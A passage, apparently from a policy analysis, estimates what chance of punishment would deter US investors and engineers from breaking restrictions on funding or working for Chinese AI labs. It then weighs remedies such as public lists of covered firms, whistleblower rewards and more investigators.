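p > G ÷ 2I

If an investor expects a $75 million stake to double, the expected gain is $75 million, and the maximum fine of $150 million is a deterrent on its own only if the chance of a penalty is above 50%. If the investor expects the stake to triple, even a certain fine would only cancel the gain. At the price Meta paid for Manus, a $75 million investment would have become about $300 million, before any dilution by later investors. That $225 million gain is one and a half times the maximum fine.

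Treasury can also force the investor to sell a banned stake. Suppose it does so at the original price, before the investor has made any profit. An investor who escapes keeps G, while one who doesn't loses 2I and gets no gain. If the case also costs the investor R in lost business, the break-even point becomes:

p = G ÷ (G + 2I + R)

These are the chances of punishment needed to deter someone considering a $75 million investment:

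| Consequences | Stake expected to double | Stake expected to quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Fine at half the maximum | 100% | Can't deter |
| Maximum fine | 50% | Can't deter |
| Maximum fine and forced sale at cost | 33% | 60% |
| The same, plus $100 million in lost business | 23% | 47% |

G should measure only the extra profit compared with obeying the law, so these figures overstate the temptation. A fund that couldn't invest in Beijing would put its $75 million somewhere else and might do nearly as well. Its managers also typically keep only about 20% of the profit, which is $15 million if the stake doubles. If their own firm had to pay a $150 million fine, a 10% chance of punishment would be enough to deter them. If the fund's outside investors paid it, the managers would have much less to fear.

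The calculation is different for a deal like Amidi's, which the rule allowed as long as someone reported it, because breaking the rule saved only the cost of a notice. If a notice takes 70 hours of work at $500 an hour, it costs $35,000, so a $200,000 fine deters if the chance of paying it is above 17.5%. The maximum fine is $377,700 or twice the stake, whichever is greater, which for deals this small is $377,700.

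Nobody knows how likely a violation is to be punished. Treasury's older data implied about 185 relevant deals over the program's first 21 months, and Treasury received about 100 notices. If the other 85 deals all took place and broke the rule, one penalty would mean that just over 1% of violations had been penalized. But many of those deals probably never happened, and Treasury may have more cases under way, so the rate could be far higher.

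A partner might accept a small risk of a fine that the firm will pay, but not the same risk of several years in prison. However, prosecutors must show that the person broke the law willfully, and a partner who relied on lawyers' advice about an unclear rule has a strong defense. Criminal liability therefore deters hidden deals much better than it deters aggressive legal arguments like the one reported in the Manus case.

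Enforcement is also weaker against an American engineer who has settled in Paris. France generally wouldn't extradite someone for work that is legal there, and an American court might have trouble collecting a fine from a person with no property in the United States. In practice, the engineer's punishment would be being unable to go home safely. That would be a serious penalty for someone with parents in Ohio, but perhaps a minor one for someone who had already decided to emigrate.

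### Do the important people comply anyway?

Large funds don't usually gamble on escaping penalties, although the arithmetic assumes that investors and engineers do. They raise money from pension funds and universities that dislike legal trouble, and they employ lawyers to avoid it. Benchmark reportedly sought legal advice before it invested. American chip-equipment companies withdrew their staff from China within days of the October 2022 rule, before BIS had punished anyone under it.

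Well-known researchers would also find it hard to hide a full-time job. The Hoover Institution used public records to trace the careers of most of the people named on DeepSeek's papers. A senior American who disappeared from a halted lab and moved to Shanghai would attract attention even without publishing a paper. Since frontier labs most want money from large funds and the skills of experienced researchers, a rule could be quite effective even if almost nobody were caught breaking it.

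This reply is mostly right about open, long-term relationships. It is less convincing for part-time advice, and labs could weaken it by no longer printing their authors' names. Good lawyers can also help a fund legally avoid what the rule was meant to prevent. Even large organizations make mistakes, as Amidi's missing notice shows. And some people ignore the law when the pay is good enough. The three Americans went to work for DarkMatter after their old employer had warned them that they needed permission.

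### Remedies

A public list of covered companies would probably help most. The COINS Act provides for a public database that identifies them, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Banks already screen payments against sanctions lists automatically, and they could screen for restricted labs the same way. Because any list lags behind new companies, Treasury would have to make clear that investing in an unlisted company isn't necessarily safe.

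Whistleblower rewards could reveal private agreements that no database contains. Since 2022, Treasury's financial-crimes bureau has been authorized to pay informants 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million for violations of rules based on IEEPA. An informant could therefore earn $15 million to $45 million from a $150 million fine, but nothing from a $200,000 fine. It is unclear whether the rewards would apply to the proposed outbound rule, because that rule is based on the Defense Production Act, though Congress could settle the question with one sentence of legislation.

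Penalties on individual engineers would often be too small to fund a reward under that formula, so a halt law would need fixed payments, perhaps $250,000 for evidence of a banned job. Informants in China would also be in danger, since an employee who sent a Beijing lab's staff records to the US government could face espionage charges. The program would work better in Paris and best in California, where a fund's former employees can hire a lawyer and speak fairly safely.

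The COINS Act provides for advisory opinions, which would help investors who are unsure how the rules apply. Covington expects Treasury to publish some of these opinions with the names removed. A published opinion on companies that build on other people's models would have been useful to Benchmark and to other funds considering similar start-ups.

More investigators would make all of these measures work better. If each investigator cost $250,000 a year, Treasury could employ 100 for $25 million. That is a sixth of the funding the COINS Act provides for, and less than a fifth of the maximum fine on a single $75 million investment. But investigators would still need an informant or the local government's help to get evidence from inside a lab in Paris or Beijing.
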